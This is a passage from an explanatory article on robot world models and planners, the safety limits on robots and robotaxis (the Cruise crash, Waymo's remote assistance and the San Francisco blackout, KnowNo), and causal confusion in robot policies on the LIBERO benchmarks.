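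V-JEPA 2's successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), does without the intermediate photographs. Its models have up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on recordings from 12 types of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Given one photograph of the final state, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. The last figure is well below V-JEPA 2's, but the task is harder because the robot has to work out for itself that it must move towards the object before moving it to its destination.

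Two VLAs on the same type of robot showed the opposite pattern. One of them, π₀.₅, succeeded in 53% of the pick-and-place trials and none of the lifting trials. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its training data. This fits the claim that a planner depends less on having practised a task, but the comparison is inexact because the VLAs received written instructions and had extra training on data from this type of robot.

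The researchers also measured how prediction improves with computing power. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The curve also suggests that the models' errors are close to the lowest possible with the present data and training method.

Training on longer predictions lowered that minimum. After training on only two steps of its own predictions, a 300-million-parameter model did better than a 1-billion-parameter one at reaching around an obstacle in simulation. With ten steps, performance rose steadily with computing power. Pushing an object was harder, and no model managed it without about ten times the training that obstacle avoidance first required. To slide the soup bowl, the model has to predict how the bowl will respond to the push, even though sliding may look simpler than lifting.

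Planning still takes several seconds, even when spread across several processors, so RoboJEPA, like the reasoning models, would need a faster controller to respond to a slip or a collision.

### GRASP and longer horizons

Planning further ahead makes it harder to search for good actions as well as to predict their results. A planner can try to improve a sequence by calculating how a small change to the first action would alter the final state, but this means multiplying together one factor for each later step. Fifty factors of 1.1 multiply to about 117, and fifty factors of 0.9 to about 0.005, so the resulting signal is far too strong or far too weak. Long tasks also often require the robot to move away from the goal first, for example to get behind a bowl before pushing it.

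GRASP, a planner that LeCun helped develop, changes how the program searches. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-based planning for world models at longer horizons*, describe how it guesses the intermediate states as well as the actions. It fixes the first state at the present one and the last at the goal, then adjusts everything in between to reduce the total mismatch:

*Σₜ ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖².*

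For the soup, GRASP might start with a guess that the bowl is halfway along the counter at the halfway point of the plan. Each term involves only neighbouring states, so the computer can work on all the terms at once without the long multiplication. GRASP also adds random noise to the guessed states to find routes it would otherwise miss.

However, the program can reduce the mismatch by choosing a meaningless intermediate state for which the network happens to give a convenient answer. GRASP therefore uses only the network's sensitivity to actions, not to the guessed states, because training covers actions much more thoroughly. It also adds a pull towards the goal at each step and occasionally runs the model forward from the real starting state to keep the plan realistic.

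Psenka and colleagues tested GRASP on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The table compares its success rate with that of the cross-entropy method:

| Horizon | Cross-entropy method | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| 50 steps | 30.2% | 43.4% |
| 60 steps | 7.2% | 26.2% |
| 80 steps | 2.8% | 10.4% |

At 40 steps the two methods did about equally well, but a typical successful search took 8.5 seconds with GRASP and 35 with the other method. At 80 steps GRASP failed nine times out of ten. A better search can't correct a wrong prediction. Regular observation would limit the errors, but Psenka and colleagues have not yet combined it with GRASP.

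### World action models

A world action model (WAM) is a network trained to predict future video and robot actions together. A team at the Chinese company Intellifusion adapted one, Nvidia's Cosmos 3, for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 100 simulated household tasks. Their system came second, completing about 41% of its test runs. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

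The network receives the current camera images, images from one and two seconds earlier, the positions of the robot's joints and a description of the task. It refines random noise in four steps into a short video of the predicted future and a matching sequence of 32 actions, which covers about two seconds. π0.7 generates actions in a similar way, but without the video.

A separate network estimates how far the task has progressed, because some views, such as the one of the closed microwave, don't show what to do next. The estimate also helps the system choose between versions of the network with extra training in picking up, placing, opening and closing.

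The system generates five candidate sequences, usually averaging their arm movements and setting the grippers by majority vote. If the candidates grasp different sides of the bowl, averaging can send the arm toward the middle, which flow matching is meant to prevent. An alternative setting avoids this by choosing the candidate most similar to the others. The system also carries part of each sequence over into the next, which should discourage it from changing sides halfway through a movement.

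The robot carries out only part of each sequence before it looks again. In one comparison, the researchers measured the average share of goal conditions met, counting a finished task as 1. The score was 0.575 when the robot normally looked again after 0.67 seconds and 0.549 when it waited 1.33 seconds. Looking more often helped a little but required the network to run twice as often.

This differs from the planning LeCun proposed because the system does not use the predicted videos to work out which of the five candidates would have the best result. The prediction affects the actions because the network learns and generates the two together, so the robot may not need the video while it works. According to He and colleagues, a project called Fast-WAM found that leaving video prediction out of training did more harm than skipping video generation afterwards.

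Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, went further and removed video generation from training as well. Their networks learned to predict a summary of future images, and the researchers discarded the part that made these predictions before the robot went to work. They tested two kinds of policy on 1,506 altered tasks from a simulated benchmark, LIBERO-Plus:

| What the network learned | Policy built on a video generator | Policy built on an image generator |
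|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 46% | 61% |
| Actions and generated future images | 55% | 65% |
| Actions and a summary of future images | 65% | 80% |

The last row gives the best result from several kinds of summary that the researchers tried, so it may slightly overstate the benefit. Predicting the future still seems to matter, because the second policy's success rate fell from 80% to 70% when it learned to predict a summary of the present image instead. These results are good evidence that learning to predict makes a better policy, but much weaker evidence that a robot should imagine the future before it acts, since these robots did not do this.

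### NovaPlan

*NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), from the Robotics and AI Institute and several American universities, uses imagined futures to choose actions. A vision-language model first proposes a step, such as "put the red block on the blue one". A video generator then produces several clips of a human hand doing this, starting from the robot's current view.

The vision-language model checks whether the right object moves, whether anything deforms or appears from nowhere, whether the motion matches the instruction, and whether the clip ends with the step completed. NovaPlan then turns the best clip into a robot movement by tracking points on the object in three dimensions. If the generated hand hides the object or the tracked motion looks impossible, NovaPlan follows the hand instead.

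After the robot moves, the vision-language model compares images taken before and after the movement with the last frame of the clip. If the step failed, the system generates new clips that lead from the current state to the same result. The robot can then grasp the object again or poke it into place with a fingertip.

NovaPlan succeeded in 23 of 30 trials of stacking blocks, sorting blocks by colour and searching drawers for a hidden object. When it stopped at the first failure instead of attempting a repair, its success rate fell from 77% to 50%. For tasks in which the order of steps matters, NovaPlan plans the whole order in advance but makes a new clip from the real scene before each step. When it reused the clips from the original plan, its success rate fell to 43%, because the blocks were no longer exactly where the clips had shown them. Each step took about 40 seconds to compute, a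 delay that can matter more in tasks where the scene changes during the wait.

### When convincing video is wrong

Critics object that a video generator learns to make clips look right, but such clips can still show something that couldn't happen. In NovaPlan, a checker that received the last frame of each clip and a trace of the object's motion chose a valid clip 98.8% of the time. Without the trace, it did so only 42.4% of the time, because a clip can end with the block in the right place after an impossible movement.

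The problem also depends on the objects the robot handles. In the 30 trials with blocks and drawers, Fu and colleagues attributed no failures to video generation once the clips had been checked. Most failures came from errors in tracking or depth. With the irregular parts of an assembly task, only one of the video generators they tried could produce a workable clip for every stage, and it often needed several attempts. They warn that a clip can pass every check and still be physically wrong, and they would not use NovaPlan unsupervised.

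An earlier Cosmos model planned poorly when Assran and colleagues gave it the same tasks as V-JEPA 2 in one laboratory. It never completed a pick-and-place task, whereas V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. However, Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action even though it considered only a tenth as many options as V-JEPA 2, so its failures may be due to this limited search as much as to poor predictions of physics.

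Supporters reply that a robot only needs to predict the effects that matter to its decision. To choose between sliding and lifting the bowl of soup, it must predict whether the bowl will tip, but not how the steam will look. Summaries outperformed generated images on LIBERO-Plus, which supports this view. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, also describes a supporting study, which found that a model's summaries are informative about actions because the model learns to predict, not because it learns to reconstruct images. There is a separate dispute about whether such predictions amount to knowledge of cause and effect.

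The reply is convincing for movement, but someone or something still has to determine which effects matter. The metal spoon takes up few pixels and hardly affects how a bowl slides, so a summary could easily leave it out. The score used to choose between plans also has to include the right effects. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA compare only the end of a predicted sequence with the goal photograph. A plan that splashes soup onto the floor outside the camera's view scores as well as one that spills nothing, and a photograph of a bowl on a table doesn't show that the soup should be hot. Assran and colleagues suggest that future systems should accept goals in words. A person could then ask for hot soup, but the model would still need a way to predict its temperature.

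## The view that people should limit the setting and stay within call

However well a robot plans, reasons or predicts, it will meet situations that its makers never considered. Many safety engineers accept this, as do roboticists who doubt that a general-purpose machine is close. Since the robot will always fail in some of these situations, they want people to arrange its work so that a failure does little harm. They would restrict where the robot works, give it a safe way to stop, and have it ask a person when it is unsure.

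Part of the sceptics' case is that today's successes are narrow. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for robots, such as opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of them. Understanding AI (2026), a technology newsletter, points out that the company trained for each task separately, using about eight hours of recordings for turning a sock inside out alone. The robot succeeded 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. The company's later model, π0.7, performs better on unfamiliar tasks but still fails too often to be trusted to handle hot soup.

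Industry analysts report the same pattern among paying customers. In TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says that when robots face tasks they are not well trained for, "the system falls apart rapidly". Most humanoid robots at work today do a few specific jobs in factories and warehouses. Bill Ray of Gartner expects them to do well in places with plenty of space and automatic doors, which robots can use without learning about handles.

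### Limiting where the robot works

The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions it is approved to drive in, such as particular streets, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves the domain. A company that wants to carry passengers without a driver must also send a statement and map of the domain to the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to a filing by the robotaxi company Waymo (2026).

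For the soup robot, the domain might be one kitchen with a dry floor, good light, plastic bowls and spoons, and no small children. If the household owns no metal spoons, the robot is much less likely to find one in the bowl, so the designer has dealt with one of the endless preconditions by changing the kitchen instead of the robot.

A fixed domain also makes test results easier to interpret. Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of July 2026. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* argues that this should be enough for a rigorous comparison with human drivers. The same article gives less weight to smooth rides with Zoox and Tesla in San Francisco, because Zoox takes the public from one storefront to a dozen or so destinations that it picked, which may be easy to reach, and Tesla covers a huge area around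 the city but keeps a safety driver in each car.

Restricting where a robot works does not control what enters that space. A map can keep a car off an unapproved street, and a similar boundary might have kept Agibot's cleaning robot inside the shop. But a child can walk into the kitchen after the robot has picked up the soup, or somebody can spill water on the floor. The robot then has to recognise that it is outside its approved conditions and do something safe with the bowl.

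### A fallback that went wrong

A minimal risk condition is the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Usually this means stopping, preferably at the side of the road. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a prominent critic of the robotaxi industry, warns that the name is misleading. He says the industry standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that makes the risk as low as possible.

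The soup robot could not simply freeze, because it might be holding the bowl at an angle. A better fallback would be to set the bowl on the nearest clear surface and back away. But this also has preconditions, including that nobody's hand is on that surface.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was driving through a San Francisco intersection with nobody inside. A woman on the far crosswalk had passed through its lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and knocked her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman reconstructed what followed from reports that Cruise had commissioned:

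| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman could meet, but the software does not consider a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking now would avoid her completely |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
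| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software begin a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) and injured her severely. It could have gone up to 100 feet if her body had not caused a wheel to slip.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains why the car moved after the collision. The software was designed to either keep the car still or pull it out of traffic after a collision, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and pulled the car over with a person underneath. The engineers who investigated for Cruise identified no hardware or software failure; the car had carried out a fallback built to clear the road after a minor bump.

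Better sensors alone would not have prevented this, because a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them only briefly and never classified them, and it had lost track of her shortly before the impact. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. He thinks a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified, and they connected within five seconds.

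Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that with its update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update corrects a known mistake by changing the collision detection software, but the next decision to move may still depend on that software interpreting a crash correctly. Koopman's rule is more cautious because it allows for the chance that the software is wrong.

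Limits also depend on regulators learning what went wrong. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the state said the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal safety agency. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

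### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests what to do while the car's software continues to steer and brake, whereas in remote driving the person controls the car from a distance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's remote staff respond only to requests from a car, do not watch it continuously, and give advice that its software can reject. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told a US senator about one exception. Some staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, though by February 2026 they had done so only in training.

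Delay matters more when a person steers a car remotely than when they answer its questions. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 25 mph a car travels 3.4 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver whose video arrives that late is steering by an old view of the road. The same delay does little harm when a car is waiting at a junction for someone to confirm that the traffic light is off.

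Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, based on an analysis of federal data by the site Electrek, describes five collisions that happened after a remote operator took over. In one, the operator drove onto a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Operators probably take over mostly in awkward places, where anyone would be more likely to hit something. We cannot calculate a collision rate without knowing how often they take over.

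Remote advice can also be harmful. Senator Edward Markey's staff questioned seven American companies about remote help, and all of them said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. To reject bad advice, a car needs some independent sign that the advice is bad, but it often asks for help because it can't interpret the scene.

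### KnowNo

The robot also needs to ask for help often enough to avoid mistakes, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, but not so often that it saves nobody any work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method from Princeton and Google DeepMind for finding a balance.

In one example, the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave", and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. Since language models can be confident and wrong, KnowNo compares these numbers with the model's record on past cases with known answers.

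Each past case gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly. With *N* past cases and a permitted error rate *ε*, the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at position

*(N + 1)(1 − ε)*, rounded up.

In a new case, the program keeps every option with a confidence of at least *1 − q̂*, where *q̂* is this score. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

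With 400 past cases and a permitted error rate of 15%, the program picks the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.88 and everything else less than 0.2, the robot heats the plastic bowl. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person wants.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions when all the cases are sorted together. The chance that it is no higher than *q̂* is therefore at least 341/401, or about 85%. When it is no higher, the right option passes the threshold, and the robot either has only that option left or asks a person, who can pick it. For a task with several steps, KnowNo scores each past task by the step where the model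 had the least confidence in the right answer, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a wheeled robot in an office kitchen, with a target of choosing the right step in 85% of trials. The robot did so in 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It completed the task in only 76% of trials, because KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of step but not the grasp. It asked for help in 67% of trials, but the researchers had deliberately made many instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less often. A better language model should also reduce requests for help, because KnowNo compensates for a poor model by asking more.

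An unforeseen change breaks the assumption that new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose the household buys ceramic bowls with a thin metal rim. The model might give "put the bowl in the microwave" a confidence of 0.95 because it classifies the bowl as ordinary ceramic. Only one option passes the threshold, so the robot goes ahead without asking. The 400 past cases contained no such bowls, so they provide no evidence of how confident the model should be about this one.

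Rare surprises cause trouble even when nothing has changed. A surprise that occurs once in 1,000 jobs has a 67% chance of being absent from a random set of 400 past cases. And since the 85% target is an average over all cases, the robot could be wrong every time the rare one occurs and still meet it. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the language model describes all the relevant objects and that the person answers correctly. If the description leaves out the metal spoon, the model may be as confident as if there were no spoon.

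### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and asking for confirmation had worked well in smaller outages.

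For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with the signals. At about 5 p.m. they began sending far more requests than usual, and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

In its filing to the state, Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars. The agency also reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation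 fire.

Help can run short suddenly when a shared surprise makes many robots need it at once. As Koopman says in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." In an invented example, 20 people answer questions from 800 cars, and each answer takes a minute. If each car normally asks once an hour, about 13 of the 20 people are busy at any moment and the cars hardly wait. If a blackout makes each car ask after every four minutes of driving, the staff can still answer only 20 questions a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes and spends about 35 of them in the queue. Any service that hires only enough people for an average day is vulnerable in the same way.

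Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context at dark signals and reduces their requests for help. An alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. These are sensible remedies for a power cut, but they would do less in other kinds of emergency. If the mobile network failed, the cars could not reach anyone. Several companies told Markey's staff that their cars would often pull over in that case, but hundreds of cars looking for a place to stop could also block a street.

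Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the blackout shows a need to regulate how companies use remote help. A good rule would be hard to write because how long a car should wait depends on how one ranks the possible harms. If cars always had to wait for a person after something unusual, the Cruise car would probably not have dragged the woman, but the queues in the blackout would have been longer. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic encouraged the company to make its cars move quickly after a collision.

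### How often the fleets need people

Nobody outside the companies knows how often robotaxis need help. All seven companies that Markey's staff questioned in early 2026 refused to say. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives also declined to say when the company would have more staff to answer requests.

Waymo's published figures set an upper limit on how much time its remote staff spend helping cars. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provided over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people around the clock make 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride even if they were never idle. That average could reflect several quick answers on every ride or a long call on one ride in fifty. It also leaves out the crews who retrieve stranded cars.

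Household robots might need much more help. If a robot did 20 jobs a day and asked a one-minute question in two-thirds of them, as often as KnowNo did in the office kitchen, it would need about 13 minutes of someone's time a day. One person working an eight-hour shift without breaks could serve about 36 homes if the questions arrived evenly. The number would be lower in practice because most households would want meals at about the same time.

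## Do these systems understand physical cause and effect?

A household robot would need to ask its owners fewer questions if it could predict what happens when it pushes a full bowl across a wet counter. Researchers disagree about whether present robots can do this, partly because "understanding cause and effect" covers several abilities. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question. An observational question is how likely a spill is when the counter happens to be wet, written *P(spill | wet)*. An interventional question is how likely a spill is after somebody wets the counter, written *P(spill | do(wet))*, where *do* means that someone set the variable instead of only observing it. A counterfactual question is whether a bowl that spilled on a wet counter would also have spilled on a dry one.

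The answers can differ a lot. Suppose that one bowl in five is too full, and that soup often slops out of such a bowl before the robot arrives. The counter is then wet 70% of the time, compared with 10% for a normal bowl. With invented numbers, the robot's chance of spilling soup as it slides the bowl might be:

| | Wet counter | Dry counter |
|---|---|---|
| Overfull bowl | 50% | 40% |
| Normal bowl | 10% | 2% |

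If the robot finds the counter wet, there is a 63.6% chance that the bowl is overfull, so

*P(spill | wet)* = 0.636 × 0.50 + 0.364 × 0.10 ≈ 0.35.

If a tester pours water on the counter whatever the bowl is like, the water is no clue to how full the bowl is, and

*P(spill | do(wet))* = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18.

On counters that happen to be dry, the robot spills soup only 5% of the time. From these observations alone, it would expect wiping a wet counter to cut the risk from 35% to 5%. The risk would actually fall to about 26%, because the bowl is probably still too full. If a dry counter never causes a spill that a wet one would have prevented, then about 74% of the spills on wet counters would still have happened if the counters had been dry, so the robot should mostly learn to watch for full bowls.

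A planner's operators and a world model's predictions both describe what would happen if an agent took an action, but the predictions can be wrong if the people in the recordings chose their actions using information the cameras didn't capture. For example, if they slid bowls only on counters that felt dry, sliding would look safe on every counter. Reasoning models do well on written tests of causal reasoning, but *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) notes that researchers still debate whether the models get their answers by reasoning about causes. Even if a model reliably predicts that wet counters are slippery, that isn't enough to predict how far a particular bowl will slide.

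### The sliding bowl

Suppose the robot pushes the bowl and lets go of it at a speed *v* of 0.5 metres per second. Friction slows the bowl at a rate of *μg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The bowl therefore slides

*d = v² / (2μg)*

before it stops. This is 3 cm if the friction coefficient is 0.4 and 13 cm if it is 0.1. If the edge of the counter is 10 cm away, the bowl stays on one counter and falls off the other.

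The two counters may look alike because a thin film of water or oil hardly shows on camera. A network trained on both to give a single best guess would predict about 8 cm, which is wrong for both. More recordings from the same camera would not improve the guess. A network that predicts "either 3 cm or 13 cm" would be more useful, because the robot could then lift the bowl or find out more.

The robot could measure the friction with a test push. If it lets go of the bowl at 0.2 metres per second, the bowl slides 5 mm with the higher friction and 2 cm with the lower. Even if the camera misjudges the distance by 3 mm, the robot can tell these apart, calculate *μ* = *v*² / (2*gd*) and predict what a faster push would do. A robot with a force sensor can measure the friction without letting go, because keeping a half-kilogram bowl moving slowly takes about 2 newtons on the first counter and 0.5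 on the second.

A planner that tracks probabilities can choose a test push to gain information, just as it can choose to look behind a cereal packet. A policy that copies people will probably make a test push only if people did so in the recordings it learned from. A test push reveals the friction only where the bowl has been, so there could still be a wet patch further along.

Contact makes small errors large because forces between touching objects can start or stop abruptly. A bowl on a tilted tray stays where it is until the tangent of the angle exceeds the coefficient of friction. If the coefficient is 0.4, the bowl slides at about 22 degrees, but if it is 0.1, the bowl stays still at 5 degrees and slides at 6. A video of the bowl on the slippery tray at 5 degrees contains almost no evidence of how close it is to sliding. Similarly, when a fingertip pushes the bowl near its centre, a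 small sideways shift in the fingertip's position can reverse the direction the bowl turns. A world model's prediction errors grow fastest at moments like these.

### Causal confusion

A robot that learns from recordings can also identify the wrong cause. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this causal confusion and gave the example of a policy that learns to drive by copying a person. In one version, the camera shows a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and in the other the dashboard is hidden.

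A policy trained to imitate a recorded driver drives worse when it can also see the brake light. In the recordings, the light is on nearly every time the driver keeps braking, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on and takes little account of the pedestrian ahead. Its predictions closely match what the recorded driver did. But when the policy drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may never start braking. Without the light, the policy has to use the pedestrian to predict when the driver will brake.

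Adding the player's previous action to the screen image had the same effect in video games. The policies copied the recorded players more accurately but scored fewer points. Low error on recorded data is therefore poor evidence that a policy has found the right cause. The proposed remedy was to train one policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting the policy act or by asking an expert.

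The soup robot could make the same mistake with its hand. In recordings of successful grasps, the operator closes the fingers when the rim of the bowl is between them, and then the arm rises. If the robot learns to lift whenever its fingers are closed, it will lift an empty hand after a missed grasp. More recordings of successful grasps would not help, because the closed fingers are holding the bowl in all of them. Recordings of failed grasps would help, which is another reason for Physical Intelligence to keep them.

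### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a widely used benchmark of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Its standard test repeats tasks from the training data with the objects in almost the same places. By 2025, many VLAs succeeded on this test more than 90% of the time. In October 2025, two teams checked what these scores meant by using perturbations, which are deliberate changes to a test to see whether the agent copes.

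*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 after changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. When objects swapped places, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. π0.5 also did badly but still succeeded 38% of the time on one of the four groups of tasks. Scores mostly stayed high when only the wording or the objects' appearance changed, so the widely quoted collapse to 0% applies to only some of the changes.

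Individual trials suggest that the robot ignored both its instructions and changes to the objects in front of it. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup, even though its task was still to fetch the dressing. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the robot closed its hand on air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still fetched the dressing.

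Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models or versions of models under seven kinds of change. These are the success rates for three of them:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
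| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

For nine of the ten models, changing the layout hurt performance less than moving the camera or changing the starting pose. The layout tests combined two changes, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with LIBERO-PRO. Adding extra objects made little difference to several models, but moving the object the robot had to pick up made them perform much worse.

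Fei and colleagues also investigated why rewording the instructions did so little harm. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on a group of object-fetching tasks, though much worse on long tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it still tended to fetch the soup. So rewording did little harm on these tasks because the model barely used the instruction.

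Causal confusion would explain much of this. In training, the bottle always stood in roughly the same place, so a policy could succeed by reaching for that place. When the researchers intervened by moving the bottle, it was no longer where the policy may have learned to reach.

Part of the collapse on changed tasks may be due to the test software. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that the software usually takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. The robot then receives the old instruction but is scored on the new goal. The paper cites a re-evaluation, posted in an online discussion, in which π0.5 completed 26% of the changed tasks with the correct instruction and 4% with the old one. This problem does not affect the results for moved objects, because moving an object does not change the instruction.

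### RageVLA and ΔWAM

RageVLA, Singh and Kanjilal's own system, copes much better with moved objects. To train it, they cut the LIBERO demonstrations into phases such as approaching and grasping, placed the objects at random, and adjusted the arm's path to match. They ran each new version in the simulator and kept those in which the robot completed the task, which gave them more than 130,000 training examples. A separate network locates the objects in the camera image, and the policy receives a list of their positions. This network's typical error on new scenes was under 3 mm.

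Averaged over all the LIBERO-PRO tests, RageVLA succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 53% for π0.5, which has about 16 times as many parameters. Singh and Kanjilal also moved the object that the robot had to pick up by increasing distances:

| Distance moved | RageVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 96.5% | 100% |
| 7 cm | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| 14 cm | 88.0% | 59.5% |
| 21 cm | 90.5% | 39.5% |
| 28 cm | 86.5% | 10.5% |

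These figures are for one direction across the table. In the other, RageVLA fell to 49.5% at 28 cm and π0.5 to 7%.

They then intervened on the policy itself by shuffling the list so that each object had another object's position, while leaving the camera images unchanged. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though the objects were in their original places, where replaying a memorised movement would have worked. This is strong evidence that the listed positions cause the robot's movements, but it does not show that the robot can predict what its movements will do to the objects.

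RageVLA's gains seem to depend on what varied in training. Singh and Kanjilal varied the positions, rooms, table surfaces and wording, but not the objects' colours or textures. When the objects changed appearance in the longer tasks, RageVLA succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 92% for π0.5. All the results come from simulation and a single training run, and the researchers did not test the varied data and the list of positions separately.

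For positions, it seems right to describe RageVLA's improvement as both wider training coverage and causal learning. Placing a bottle at random breaks the link between the bottle and its usual place, so the policy can learn that it has to reach for wherever the bottle is. This is a causal relation that the policy can apply to places that never appeared in training. But the policy can learn only about things that varied in the data, and nobody designed the data to vary friction.

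*ΔWAM* (2026) takes a different approach, aimed at the effects of actions. Its starting point is that a demonstration shows only one movement and its result, and not what would have happened if the arm had moved slightly differently. The researchers had a second network, which generates video from a robot's actions, predict the result of each recorded movement and of eight slightly altered ones. The differences between these videos show which parts of the scene depend on the arm. The robot's own network then learns to predict the real recorded future, with an extra penalty for errors in those parts:

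*penalty = a‖e‖² + b‖Qᵀe‖².*

Here *e* is the prediction error, *Q* contains the directions in which the altered movements changed the future, and *a* and *b* are the weights. An error in predicting the wallpaper increases only the first term, while an error in predicting the bowl's path increases both.

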